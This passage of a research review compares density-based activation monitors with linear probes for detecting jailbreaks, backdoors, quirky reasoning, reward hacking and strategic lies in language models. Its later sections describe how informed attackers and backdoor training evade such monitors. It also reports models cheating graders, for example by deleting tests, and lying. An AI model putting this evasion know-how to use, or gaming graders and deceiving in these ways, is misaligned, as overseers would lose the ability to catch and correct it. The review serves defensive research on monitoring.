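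Many of these false alarms seem to come from dangerous-sounding topics. The Gaussians called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 0.47 times per prompt on 250 safe but sensitive questions from XSTest, a collection designed to expose needless refusals. Even the Alpaca figure is well above the 0.5% false positive rate that the threshold was meant to give, probably because a response of up to 128 tokens gives the score many chances to cross the threshold.

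With the judge, refusals on XSTest rose by only 1.5 percentage points, but this increase doesn't count false alarms on the 37% of prompts that Vicuna already refused on its own. The system relies mostly on the judge to distinguish a dangerous topic from a dangerous answer, while the Gaussians mainly save time. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the Gaussians gave the same false positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 for the full system.

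### Tracking a prompt's neighbours through the layers

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare each new prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts instead of fitting Gaussians. None of the prompts in the bank are jailbreaks.

At every layer, the method sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by the distance between their last-token activations and the new prompt's. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the sorted list. The average is 5.5 if these are also the ten nearest prompts overall, and 15.5 if exactly ten harmful prompts are closer than all of them. A model with 32 layers gives a sequence of 32 averages per prompt. An isolation forest, fitted only to sequences from harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences.

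This is formally a one-class detector because the isolation forest learns only from harmless sequences. But those sequences depend on labelled harmful prompts, so the method is contrastive in practice. A prompt far from everything in the bank gets a high rank only if harmful examples are closer to it than harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues expected jailbreaks to resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others. In their example, the jailbreaks moved closer to the harmful requests around layers 16–20 and back towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that signs of harm fade in later layers.

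Across ten kinds of jailbreak that were new to the detector, the mean AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models. Averaged over the models, gibberish suffixes were the easiest to detect (0.961) and persuasive rewrites the hardest (0.914). This difference is in the expected direction but small, and the AUROC was about 0.95 for two other attacks that use a language model to write fluent prompts. The lowest AUROC was 0.835, for an attack on Vicuna. In a test on gibberish suffixes, recall was 93% at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%.

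The researchers also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the method flagged only 2% of dangerous-sounding prompts from the OR-Bench dataset, while a detector that uses a GPT model to judge prompts flagged 55%. However, 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in the method's bank also came from OR-Bench. The method may have learned to recognize that dataset, which would explain why it flagged these prompts less often than ordinary ones. This may not fully explain the result, because giving OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors helped less and often lowered their recall. Testing the method without OR-Bench in its bank would show how much those prompts contribute.

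The harmful data has a similar overlap. Zhang and colleagues state that their bank and test data come from different datasets, but AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied the requests behind the test jailbreaks and about a third of the harmful bank. A jailbreak might score highly because it resembles a request in the bank. Another of their experiments suggests that this isn't a major problem. On Llama-2, banks whose harmful prompts all came from AdvBench had a mean AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.884 for banks that used a different collection, PKU-SafeRLHF.

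The source of the harmless prompts made more difference. With PKU-SafeRLHF as the harmful source, AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless prompts came from Dolly but 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. The mean over all combinations was 0.880, well below the standard bank's 0.938 on three attacks. The standard bank mixes several sources and includes OR-Bench, while these banks apparently did neither, so either difference could explain the gap.

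### The missing linear probe

Neither *TrajGuard* nor Zhang and colleagues compare their detector with a linear probe on the same activations. Both had labelled harmless and harmful prompts, so training a probe would have taken little extra work. For *TrajGuard*, the comparison would have shown whether the curved boundary between the two Gaussians improves on a straight one.

Zhang and colleagues include two related detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations align with a fixed direction associated with refusals. HSF is a small neural network that reads the last few tokens at the final layer. The recall columns show recall on jailbreaks with gibberish suffixes.

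| Detector | AUROC, Llama-2 | AUROC, Llama-3 | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Vicuna | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranks, all layers | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 | 74% | 93% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 52% | 83% |
| HSF | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 | 0.710 | 19% | 31% |

These results don't show that neighbour ranks are better than a linear probe. HiddenDetect's direction comes from refusal phrases, not from labelled prompts, and HSF reads only the final layer, where signs of harm may already have faded. On LLaVA, a model that processes images, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.928, close to the 0.940 for neighbour ranks, but it flagged 23% of harmless inputs that looked dangerous, compared with 1.4% for neighbour ranks.

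In the most direct comparison, by Chen and colleagues, a linear probe on LLaMA3-8B detected more than twice as many bad cases as the Mahalanobis distance at the same false positive rate. Not all of those cases were jailbreaks, but the result suggests that a one-class Gaussian is a weak choice when labelled harmful examples are available.

### Harm, wording or source

A detector can score well in these experiments without responding to harm. The jailbreaks typically start from one collection of harmful requests, and the harmless prompts come from other collections with their own style and typical length. A detector could separate them by recognising the unusual wording of the attack or the style of the collection. Three kinds of prompt would help to tell these explanations apart:

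| Test prompt | If it responds to harm | If it responds to odd wording | If it responds to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words, from a new source | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Harmless request inside a jailbreak template | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Harmless request in the style of the harmful collection | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The evidence suggests that one-class detectors respond largely to wording. For example, the layerwise monitor from the backdoor experiments flagged "AI without rules" prompts on Llama far more often than plain harmful requests. Contrastive detectors seem to respond more to topic, since *TrajGuard*'s Gaussians triggered about eight times as often on sensitive harmless questions as on general instructions. Sensitivity to topic is useful in a first filter because dangerous topics and harmful requests often go together, but it would be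 a serious problem in a monitor that blocked responses by itself.

Controlling for topic requires a separate test in which the harmful and harmless prompts differ as little as possible. Liu and colleagues illustrate their training data with a question about manufacturing illegal drugs and another about grilling salmon, which a probe could separate by topic alone. Another of their pairs describes red-haired people in a living room, with sexualised wording in one version and neutral wording in the other. Pairs like this are harder to separate by topic, though single words can still distinguish the two versions. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompts' words would show how much of the result requires activations.

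Researchers could test whether a detector responds to the conflict between recognising harm and complying by comparing successful and failed jailbreaks that use the same template and kinds of request. Both contain the harmful request and the odd wording, but the model complies only in the successful ones. A detector that scores them equally may still be good at blocking attacks, but it is detecting the attempt rather than an abnormal decision inside the model.

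## Detecting a switch to a different reasoning rule

A model can change how it works out an answer while the question and the reply both look ordinary. Backdoors and jailbreaks, by contrast, often leave traces in the text, such as an odd phrase or a repeated insult. Researchers study these changes in reasoning with quirky models, such as those that answer differently for Alice and Bob.

### Alice and Bob

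Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave each set two answer keys, one correct and one based on a faulty rule. They then fine-tuned eight language models on each set, so that a model followed the correct key if the prompt mentioned Alice and the faulty one if it mentioned Bob. The table shows six of the question sets.

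| Task | Question | What Bob's rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" |
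| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Whether it contains words from a list of positive ones |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. The two rules agree on Tokyo, which is both northern and east of Greenwich, but disagree on Sydney. A detector that only recognised wrong answers would therefore miss many cases in which the model used Bob's rule.

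The detector learns only from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, because people could realistically check those. It then has to distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest quarter from Alice's. Alice's answers to hard questions also differ from the trusted training examples, so the detector must flag the change of rule without flagging the added difficulty.

Mallen and colleagues combined a density monitor with linear probes. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct answer to Alice's easy questions. They then fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of probe outputs, which had one number per layer, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. With the best probes, the mean AUROC was 0.95. This is a strong result, but the probes had already reduced thousands of dimensions to a few dozen related to the correct answer, which removed most of the irrelevant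 variation that makes a Mahalanobis detector less accurate.

Used on its own, the best kind of probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, predicted the correct answers to Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.79, even though the model was trained to answer those questions by the faulty rule. A developer could compare the probe's answer with the model's and flag disagreements, but this would miss every case where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer.

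### More names and a second model

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used 12 other names from each group. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made the anomalies harder to detect, or no easier, on every task except modular addition.

Johnston and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to raw activations at each layer and combined the layers' scores. The mean AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. In its account of the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI reports an AUROC of 0.871 for the same kind of detector and includes results for each task. The next table uses EleutherAI's figures for Mistral and Johnston and colleagues' figures for Llama. The last column shows results for a supervised probe trained on common misconceptions.

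| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, misconception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.408 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | not reported |
| Squaring | 1.000 | not reported | not reported |
| Population | 0.491 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.988 | 0.842 |
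| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.687 | 0.523 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.595 | 0.605 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.562 |

Llama's average understates the detector's performance a little. On hemisphere, SciQ and NLI, Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was no change of rule to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but 0.741 is the average over all ten tasks. Without those three it would be 0.857. The lack of a rule change doesn't explain the failures on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule and the detector was still close to chance.

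On modular addition, the detector separated the two groups of names perfectly, even though Mistral's answers hardly depended on the name. The detector may have picked up the model's internal record of which group a name belonged to, whether or not that record affected the answer. Fine-tuning had taught the model to sort all 32 names, including those the detector had not seen. Perfect scores on the other arithmetic tasks may partly reflect the same thing. Detecting a name's group could still be useful in a monitor, but it is closer to detecting a trigger than to detecting faulty reasoning.

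On SciQ, an accidental label imbalance made some of Bob's answers look more normal than Alice's. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". When the two rules disagreed on a hard question, Alice usually answered "false" and Bob usually answered "true", so Bob's answer matched the trusted set. On those questions, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that used only the top principal components had an AUROC of 0.195 on Mistral. The same imbalance in the population task did not visibly hurt detection on Mistral, so its effect is hard to predict.

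Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector based on how activations affect the model's output. It uses attribution patching to estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) were replaced with its average. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these effects. On Mistral's NLI task it reached an AUROC of 0.957, while detectors based on the activations themselves stayed near chance. This is encouraging because the method is closer to Christiano's original idea of checking why a model produced its output. On average, however, it did no better than the best activation detectors, and combining effects with activations didn't help.

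EleutherAI, where two of the paper's three authors work, called the Llama results discouraging. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it made the work a lower priority.

### The misconception probe

The last column of the table gives the closest direct comparison between a density monitor and a supervised probe on this problem. The researchers generated common misconceptions and correct statements, trained a probe to separate them, and used its score to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's. They adapted the method from Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes but used misconceptions instead of deception because they thought misconceptions would be closer to Bob's mistakes.

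The probe's mean AUROC was 0.642 over only six tasks, and the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.806 on the same six. The probe did better only on SciQ, by 0.01. Three of the missing arithmetic tasks have averages over single layers, which were between 0.411 and 0.499, so including these tasks would probably have widened the gap.

The probe's training examples contained neither Alice nor Bob, and the property it learned is poorly suited to this task. For example, the statement "17 + 25 = 52" is false whichever name follows it. A probe that recognises false statements should give both versions a similar score, so an AUROC near 0.5 is expected. This result does not show that density monitors are better than probes at detecting deception.

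The probe's good results on population and hemisphere are more surprising. In the original versions of these tasks, the question is what Alice or Bob thinks about a city. This might lead the model to represent a person's mistaken belief, though that is only a guess.

Johnston and colleagues did not include a probe trained on labelled prompts from both groups of names and tested on new ones, which would have been a fair comparison. Even so, that probe would be trained to detect a faulty rule, so its results would show little about whether a probe trained on some lies can detect others. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) reports that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, and that probes trained on true and false statements are significantly worse at detecting this than at detecting lies.

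### What richer densities added

Johnston and colleagues tested several more flexible densities, which could in principle fit the trusted activations better than a single Gaussian, but the gains were small or absent.

Some detectors also had access to the test data, without labels. One computed a likelihood ratio between a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data and another fitted to the test data, and its mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.828. A second refined the same two Gaussians as a mixture by expectation–maximisation, and its mean was only 0.778.

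The mixture and the likelihood ratio performed about equally well on the seven tasks that both covered, with best-layer averages of 0.803 and 0.805. The mixture's overall average looks lower because it leaves out multiplication and modular addition, two tasks on which the likelihood ratio was perfect at its best layer. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector, which never saw the test data, averaged 0.796 at its own best layer. The mixture had only one component for normal data and one for suspect data, so the experiment provides little evidence about mixtures with thousands of components, which might represent normal activations more finely.

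Quantum entropy scoring made better use of the unlabelled data, with a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral. It whitens the test activations using the trusted set's covariance, then looks for directions in which their variance is above 1. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the most variable direction. If a fraction p of the test examples shifts by δ standard deviations in the same direction, the variance there rises by

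p(1 − p)δ²

With p = 0.5 and δ = 5, the variance rises from 1 to 7.25, and the detector can find the direction without any labels. It then works much like a linear probe. On Mistral's sentiment task, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.687 for the Mahalanobis detector.

The method depends on anomalies being common and similar to one another. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the same shift would raise the variance by 0.0025, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing many suspect examples than to catching a rare lie the first time it occurs. On Llama, its mean was also lower, at 0.791.

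The normalising flow had the lowest mean AUROC of the density methods, 0.581 on Llama. It was perfect on squaring but scored 0.489 on addition, where the Mahalanobis detector was perfect. This is weak evidence against flows in general, because EleutherAI had trained this one on activations from the original Llama, not on those from the quirky model's trusted answers, and the score left out the term that accounts for how the flow stretches space. Fitting a Mahalanobis detector to the flow's outputs on the trusted set raised the mean to 0.737, almost the same as for raw activations.

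The remaining detectors gave similar results. Local outlier factor, which compares an activation with its nearest trusted neighbours, averaged 0.762 on Llama. A sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a small number of active features, gave 0.737 when activations were scored by how many of their active features never appeared in the trusted set.

### Why the detectors succeed and fail together

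Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by their AUROCs on each task and layer. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder's feature count. The researchers suggest that detectors based on activations end up drawing the same distinctions.

That conclusion is stronger than the correlations support. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task while missing different examples, and the correlations compare only the AUROCs. They may also be inflated by the results on Llama, the only model on which the researchers tested the autoencoder. AUROCs there are near 1 on most arithmetic tasks and near 0.5 on most others, so any two reasonable detectors would correlate strongly. The results do show that switching to another density is unlikely to help on a task where the Mahalanobis detector fails. The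 correlation with the attribution detector was lower, at 0.60.

Success depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two means and the denominator adds up the variance in every direction. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01. Few performed badly when it was above 0.1, although SciQ was an exception.

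The earlier Gaussian calculation predicts roughly these limits. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in both models, with a variance of 1 in each. Then S = 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations between Alice and Bob, and a Mahalanobis detector centred on Alice's activations has an AUROC of about 0.63. At S = 0.1, the shift is about 20 standard deviations and the AUROC is about 0.999. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so part of the match may be coincidence.

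As with the biography trigger, the activations can contain the information even when a density monitor fails. A linear probe aimed along the shift at S = 0.01 would have an AUROC above 0.9999. Labelled examples might therefore have made some of the failed tasks easy, perhaps including population and sentiment on Llama.

### Reward hacking

Quirky models switch rules because someone trained them to. In reward hacking, a model switches from solving a task to exploiting the way its work is graded, for example by deleting a failing test. This switch is closer to a real problem, and it can involve deception if the model presents the result as an honest solution.

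In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In one setting the model could rewrite the tests, and in another it could change only its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most attempts by checking for shortcuts such as weakened tests or hard-coded outputs, and a simple rule marked the rest as honest.

Their main activation monitor is close to a linear probe. It normalises the activations from two layers at each token, gives every token a linear score, and averages the eight highest scores. The AUROCs in the table compare only attempts at the same problem, so a monitor can't do well by identifying the problems where cheating is more likely.

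| Monitor | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B judging the text | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. Simple features of the finished code did nearly as well as the activations, so these shortcuts were mostly detectable without looking inside the model. However, an activation monitor can raise an alarm before the model has finished writing.

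When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful hacks as hacks in the monitors' training data, the AUROC for detecting attempts to hack editable tests fell to between 0.133 and 0.650. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training data had succeeded, so the monitors were trained to treat the other 97% as good behaviour. A density monitor would not need these labels, but it could repeat the mistake if its trusted set contained everything that hadn't fooled the grader, because failed hacks would then count as normal.

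Most of the shortcuts came from prompts that openly permitted them. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, shortcuts fell to 0.9% of attempts, or 37 cases. The activation monitor, with its threshold set for 1% false positives on the main data, caught 73% of these and flagged 0.1% of honest attempts. When the model could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" from the prompt made little difference, and the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts.

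The monitors transferred less well to new kinds of hack. When the researchers left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it was 0.76–0.82. On a different set of programming problems, the monitor in the table scored 0.634, although a version that learned how to weight the tokens scored 0.917. A density monitor might be useful here because it doesn't need examples of the new hack, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one. A developer could use their data to do so, by fitting a density to the honest attempts and testing it on the same activations.

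The activation monitor's score also served as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor kept working as the model changed. A penalty based on word frequencies failed because the model learned to write shortcuts with different wording.

Two other studies cover parts of the missing comparison. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier trained on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on reward hacks and the other only on ordinary instructions. The labels indicate which version wrote each response, so the classifier could learn other effects of the fine-tuning as well as the hacking.

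*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) comes closer to a density monitor. It groups internal states into clusters without labels, then scores each new state by how much more it resembles a cluster associated with hacking than any other cluster. Averaged over 278 hacked responses, this score rose before the first token that annotators had marked as hacking. However, the text before that token could already discuss the exploit, and the researchers used a validation set to choose which clusters counted as hacking. The score also doesn't measure how improbable a state is, as a density monitor would.

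### Strategic deception

No published experiment appears to have tested a density monitor and a linear probe on the same strategically deceptive responses, using the same model's activations. Claims that one detects strategic deception better than the other therefore rest on indirect evidence.

*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) is probably the closest to such a test. It applies the Mahalanobis distance, principal components and two kinds of autoencoder to Llama-2 activations from three behaviours: a backdoor, deception, and deception by a model aware that it might be detected. This tests density methods on the right kind of target, but the paper doesn't fit a probe to the same activations, so it can't show which approach works better. Haselhorst and colleagues used their imitation method to find signs of deliberate underperformance on multiple-choice tests, but they didn't compare it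 with a probe either.

There is much more evidence on probes, and recent results suggest that the choice of deceptive responses would determine the outcome of any comparison. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates lies that models were instructed to tell from lies they told without such an instruction. The detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed lies. On the spontaneous lies, it was 0.54–0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.53–0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Spontaneous lies made up about 9% of the deceptive test responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one, so an overall average would almost completely hide the detector's poor performance on them.

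Detectors also miss many lies when their false positive rate is kept low. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) compares six detectors on a benchmark of several kinds of lie. With thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. A probe generally scored these lies higher than honest answers but flagged none of them at its threshold.

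The same paper separates knowledge from wording by placing the same denial after questions whose answers the model knew and after questions that nobody could answer. The denial is a lie only after the first kind of question, and since the wording is identical, a detector has to use what the model knows. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a method that takes less work, training probes on statements that the surrounding text shows to be false. The labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs, so researchers can reuse them across models. The paper reports that these probes detect sabotage and some deception that a model never puts into words.

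Either kind of dataset could support the missing comparison. Researchers would fit the density to honest responses from the same scenarios and compare it with two probes, one trained on a different kind of deception and the other on labelled examples of the target kind. The first probe is the realistic alternative to density monitoring for unknown threats. The second would show whether the activations contain a usable linear signal, which researchers would need to know to interpret a failure by the other two detectors. All three detectors would need to use the same layers and tokens, and the test set would need to include a reasonable number of spontaneous lies.

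## How density monitors hold up against informed attackers

Nearly all the results so far come from jailbreaks and backdoors that weren't designed to evade a density monitor. Such tests can greatly overstate how well a monitor will do against an informed attacker, who knows the detector and tries to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 was an activation monitor. Four were detectors that classify text, and attackers beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

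Activation monitors have the same weakness. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that informed attackers could make both probes and density monitors miss most harmful cases. In the 2024 version of the paper, activations that passed a density monitor often passed probes too, but not the reverse. This fits the geometry described earlier, since an activation that passes a probe can still be far from normal in another direction. They also found that some probe designs held up better than others, and that evading a monitor made a model worse at writing database code. This loss of ability matters to defenders because a monitor is still useful if attackers can evade it only by giving up the harmful behaviour.

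### What a fair test fixes

A fair test has to specify what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside the model from those who see only its output scores or only its text. For a density monitor, full access would also include the mean, the covariance and the threshold. Keeping these secret may not help much. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector for images, set to a 5% false positive rate, caught every attack until the attacker took such detectors into account, and then caught none. A second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used, also caught none.

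The attacker also needs enough time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker with a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in a day. They also recommend testing defences against human attackers, and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Their automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

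An attack should count as successful only if the model still does what the attacker wanted. In one test in *Revisiting JBShield*, all 100 altered prompts got past a jailbreak detector, but none produced a harmful answer. The program that classifies answers as harmful or harmless can make mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

The test has to fix the false positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every attack. Evaluators should set the threshold on ordinary inputs and keep it the same during the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for a related kind of defence that also measures how much useful work the protected system still completes. The protocol states in advance what it would mean for the attacks to succeed or fail, which makes a bad result harder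 to explain away.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that checks for two signals, each at a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers reported that informed attackers never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* describes a new attack that succeeded on up to 53% of prompts in the main tests. The researchers then studied the attack prompts' activations and designed a density monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification, to catch those prompts.

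The monitor starts from a refusal direction at each layer ℓ, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

r_ℓ = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

It measures the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activation at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives a profile of 15 numbers. The researchers fitted one Gaussian to the profiles of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 harmful prompts, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for both. The score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances:

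score(x) = min(D_harmless(x), D_harmful(x))

A high score means that the prompt resembles neither group. An openly harmful request can pass because it resembles one of them, so stopping it depends on the model refusing.

Using 15 numbers instead of thousands makes the Mahalanobis distance much more sensitive. In the earlier Gaussian example, a shift of five standard deviations gave 2% recall in 4,096 dimensions at a 1% false positive rate. The same shift would give about 79% recall in 15 dimensions at the same false positive rate, provided that all of it shows up in those 15 numbers.

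On 164 prompts from the attack it was built for, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all of them at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at 1%. The researchers fitted the monitor without any jailbreaks, but they designed it after seeing how these prompts differed from normal ones, so these results are not an independent test. They also tested nine other kinds of jailbreak at the 5% false positive rate. The monitor caught at least 96% of the prompts in each of six kinds, including prompts in Zulu and in an encoded form, but only 72% and 58% in two kinds written to read naturally.

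In the informed test, the attacker knew the model's weights, the refusal directions, both Gaussians and the threshold. An attack counted as successful if the monitor missed it and an automatic judge rated the answer unsafe. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 harmful requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. With only 100 requests, the true success rate of this attack could easily be from 3% to 14%.

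According to the researchers, the monitor holds up because the attacker has to suppress the model's refusal while preserving a normal refusal profile, and these goals conflict. They report that suppressing refusal was easy, succeeding on about 95% of prompts, and that nearly all the attack's failures came from detection. Such a conflict would be valuable because the attacker couldn't remove it by trying harder.

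However, it isn't clear that the two aims conflict in the way the researchers describe. The model doesn't refuse harmless prompts either, so suppressing refusal should make a harmful prompt's profile look more like a harmless one. The researchers report that harmless prompts have positive cosines with the refusal direction and harmful prompts negative ones. But by their own definition,

r_ℓ·μ_harmful − r_ℓ·μ_harmless = ‖r_ℓ‖² > 0

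so harmful prompts should on average lie further along the direction. A reversed sign in the code or the text would explain the discrepancy. It wouldn't affect the detector, because Mahalanobis distances stay the same when every number changes sign, but it would undermine the explanation. The researchers' other suggestion is more convincing. Prompts from the original attack looked intermediate at layer 18 but closer to harmful ones at layer 32, so an attacker who controls the profile at one layer may have little control over it at later layers.

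The 7% may also reflect a weak attack. The paper's text describes an attack that moves the profile towards the profiles of harmless prompts, but the printed formula rewards moving it away from them. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the attack partly helped the detector.

Two other results suggest that the monitor is less robust than the 7% implies. Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, which also measures alignment with a refusal direction but reduces it to a single score, against an informed attacker. Its detection rate fell to nearly zero, and the attack produced undetected harmful answers on 78% of prompts for Llama-2 and 90% for Vicuna. Representation Trajectory Verification uses more information, so it could well do better, but only an equally strong attack would show how much. One kind of naturally written jailbreak also passed the monitor 42% of the time without targeting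 it. A prompt that passes may not get a harmful answer, but a test of informed attackers should let them start from such prompts.

### Backdoors trained to pass a monitor

In the next two tests, attackers control the model's training and can try to hide a backdoor from a monitor they know about. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports such a test on three backdoors in Llama-3-8B. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor as the attacker put more weight on evasion. The first figure in each cell is for the full monitor, and the second is for a version that reads only one layer.

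| Weight on evasion | Inserted word | Opening phrase | Instruction-like opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% / 97% | 2% / 98.5% | 0% / 35% |
| 5 | 16.5% / 90% | 4% / 97% | 76.5% / 100% |

Monitoring all the layers made a much bigger difference here than in the ordinary tests, where the two versions had almost the same average attack success on Llama. A developer who expects informed attackers therefore has good reason to monitor every layer, even if one layer looks sufficient on known backdoors. But the full monitor still missed most prompts with the third trigger at the highest setting, even with a generous target false positive rate of 10%.

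The researchers suggest that hiding the first two backdoors any better would have stopped them from working. This may be true, but they don't report how often the backdoors still worked after this training. If the third one had mostly stopped working, the 76.5% would greatly overstate the attacker's success. The attacker also had slightly less than full knowledge, because the training used measurements from the original model, while the defender calibrates the monitor on the finished one. The researchers did not test informed attackers who control only the prompt, so it is unknown whether the monitor's high detection rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections would hold against them.

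Haselhorst and colleagues measured whether the backdoor survived. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations, then ranks groups of prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The attacker knew the method but not which ordinary prompts the defender would use. They tested the backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, in one version without evasion and six with it. The last column gives the rank of a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter among the 518 groups.

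| Version | Fires when triggered | Fires when it should not | Rank of the telltale group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Evasive 1 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Evasive 2 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Evasive 3 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Evasive 4 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Evasive 5 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| Evasive 6 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The table does show that suppressing the signal weakens the backdoor, but whether it weakens it enough depends on what the attacker needs. A backdoor that works 48% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 86% of the time. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the telltale group in five of the six evasive versions. However, these backdoors also fired on prompts that should not have triggered them,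 so ordinary testing might find them.

The test covers only one backdoor, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. The ranks are also for prompts about a neighbouring topic, not for triggered prompts. Triggered prompts scored far higher than these in the version without evasion, so they might still stand out in the evasive versions, but the researchers don't report triggered-prompt scores for those versions.

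### An upper bound on robustness

An attack can put an upper limit on a monitor's robustness, but its failure doesn't show that other attacks would fail too. The 7% success rate against Representation Trajectory Verification therefore means that an attacker with the same access can succeed at least that often on similar requests. A stronger attack could raise the figure, and further tests of the same attack couldn't rule this out. Nasr and colleagues likewise write that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

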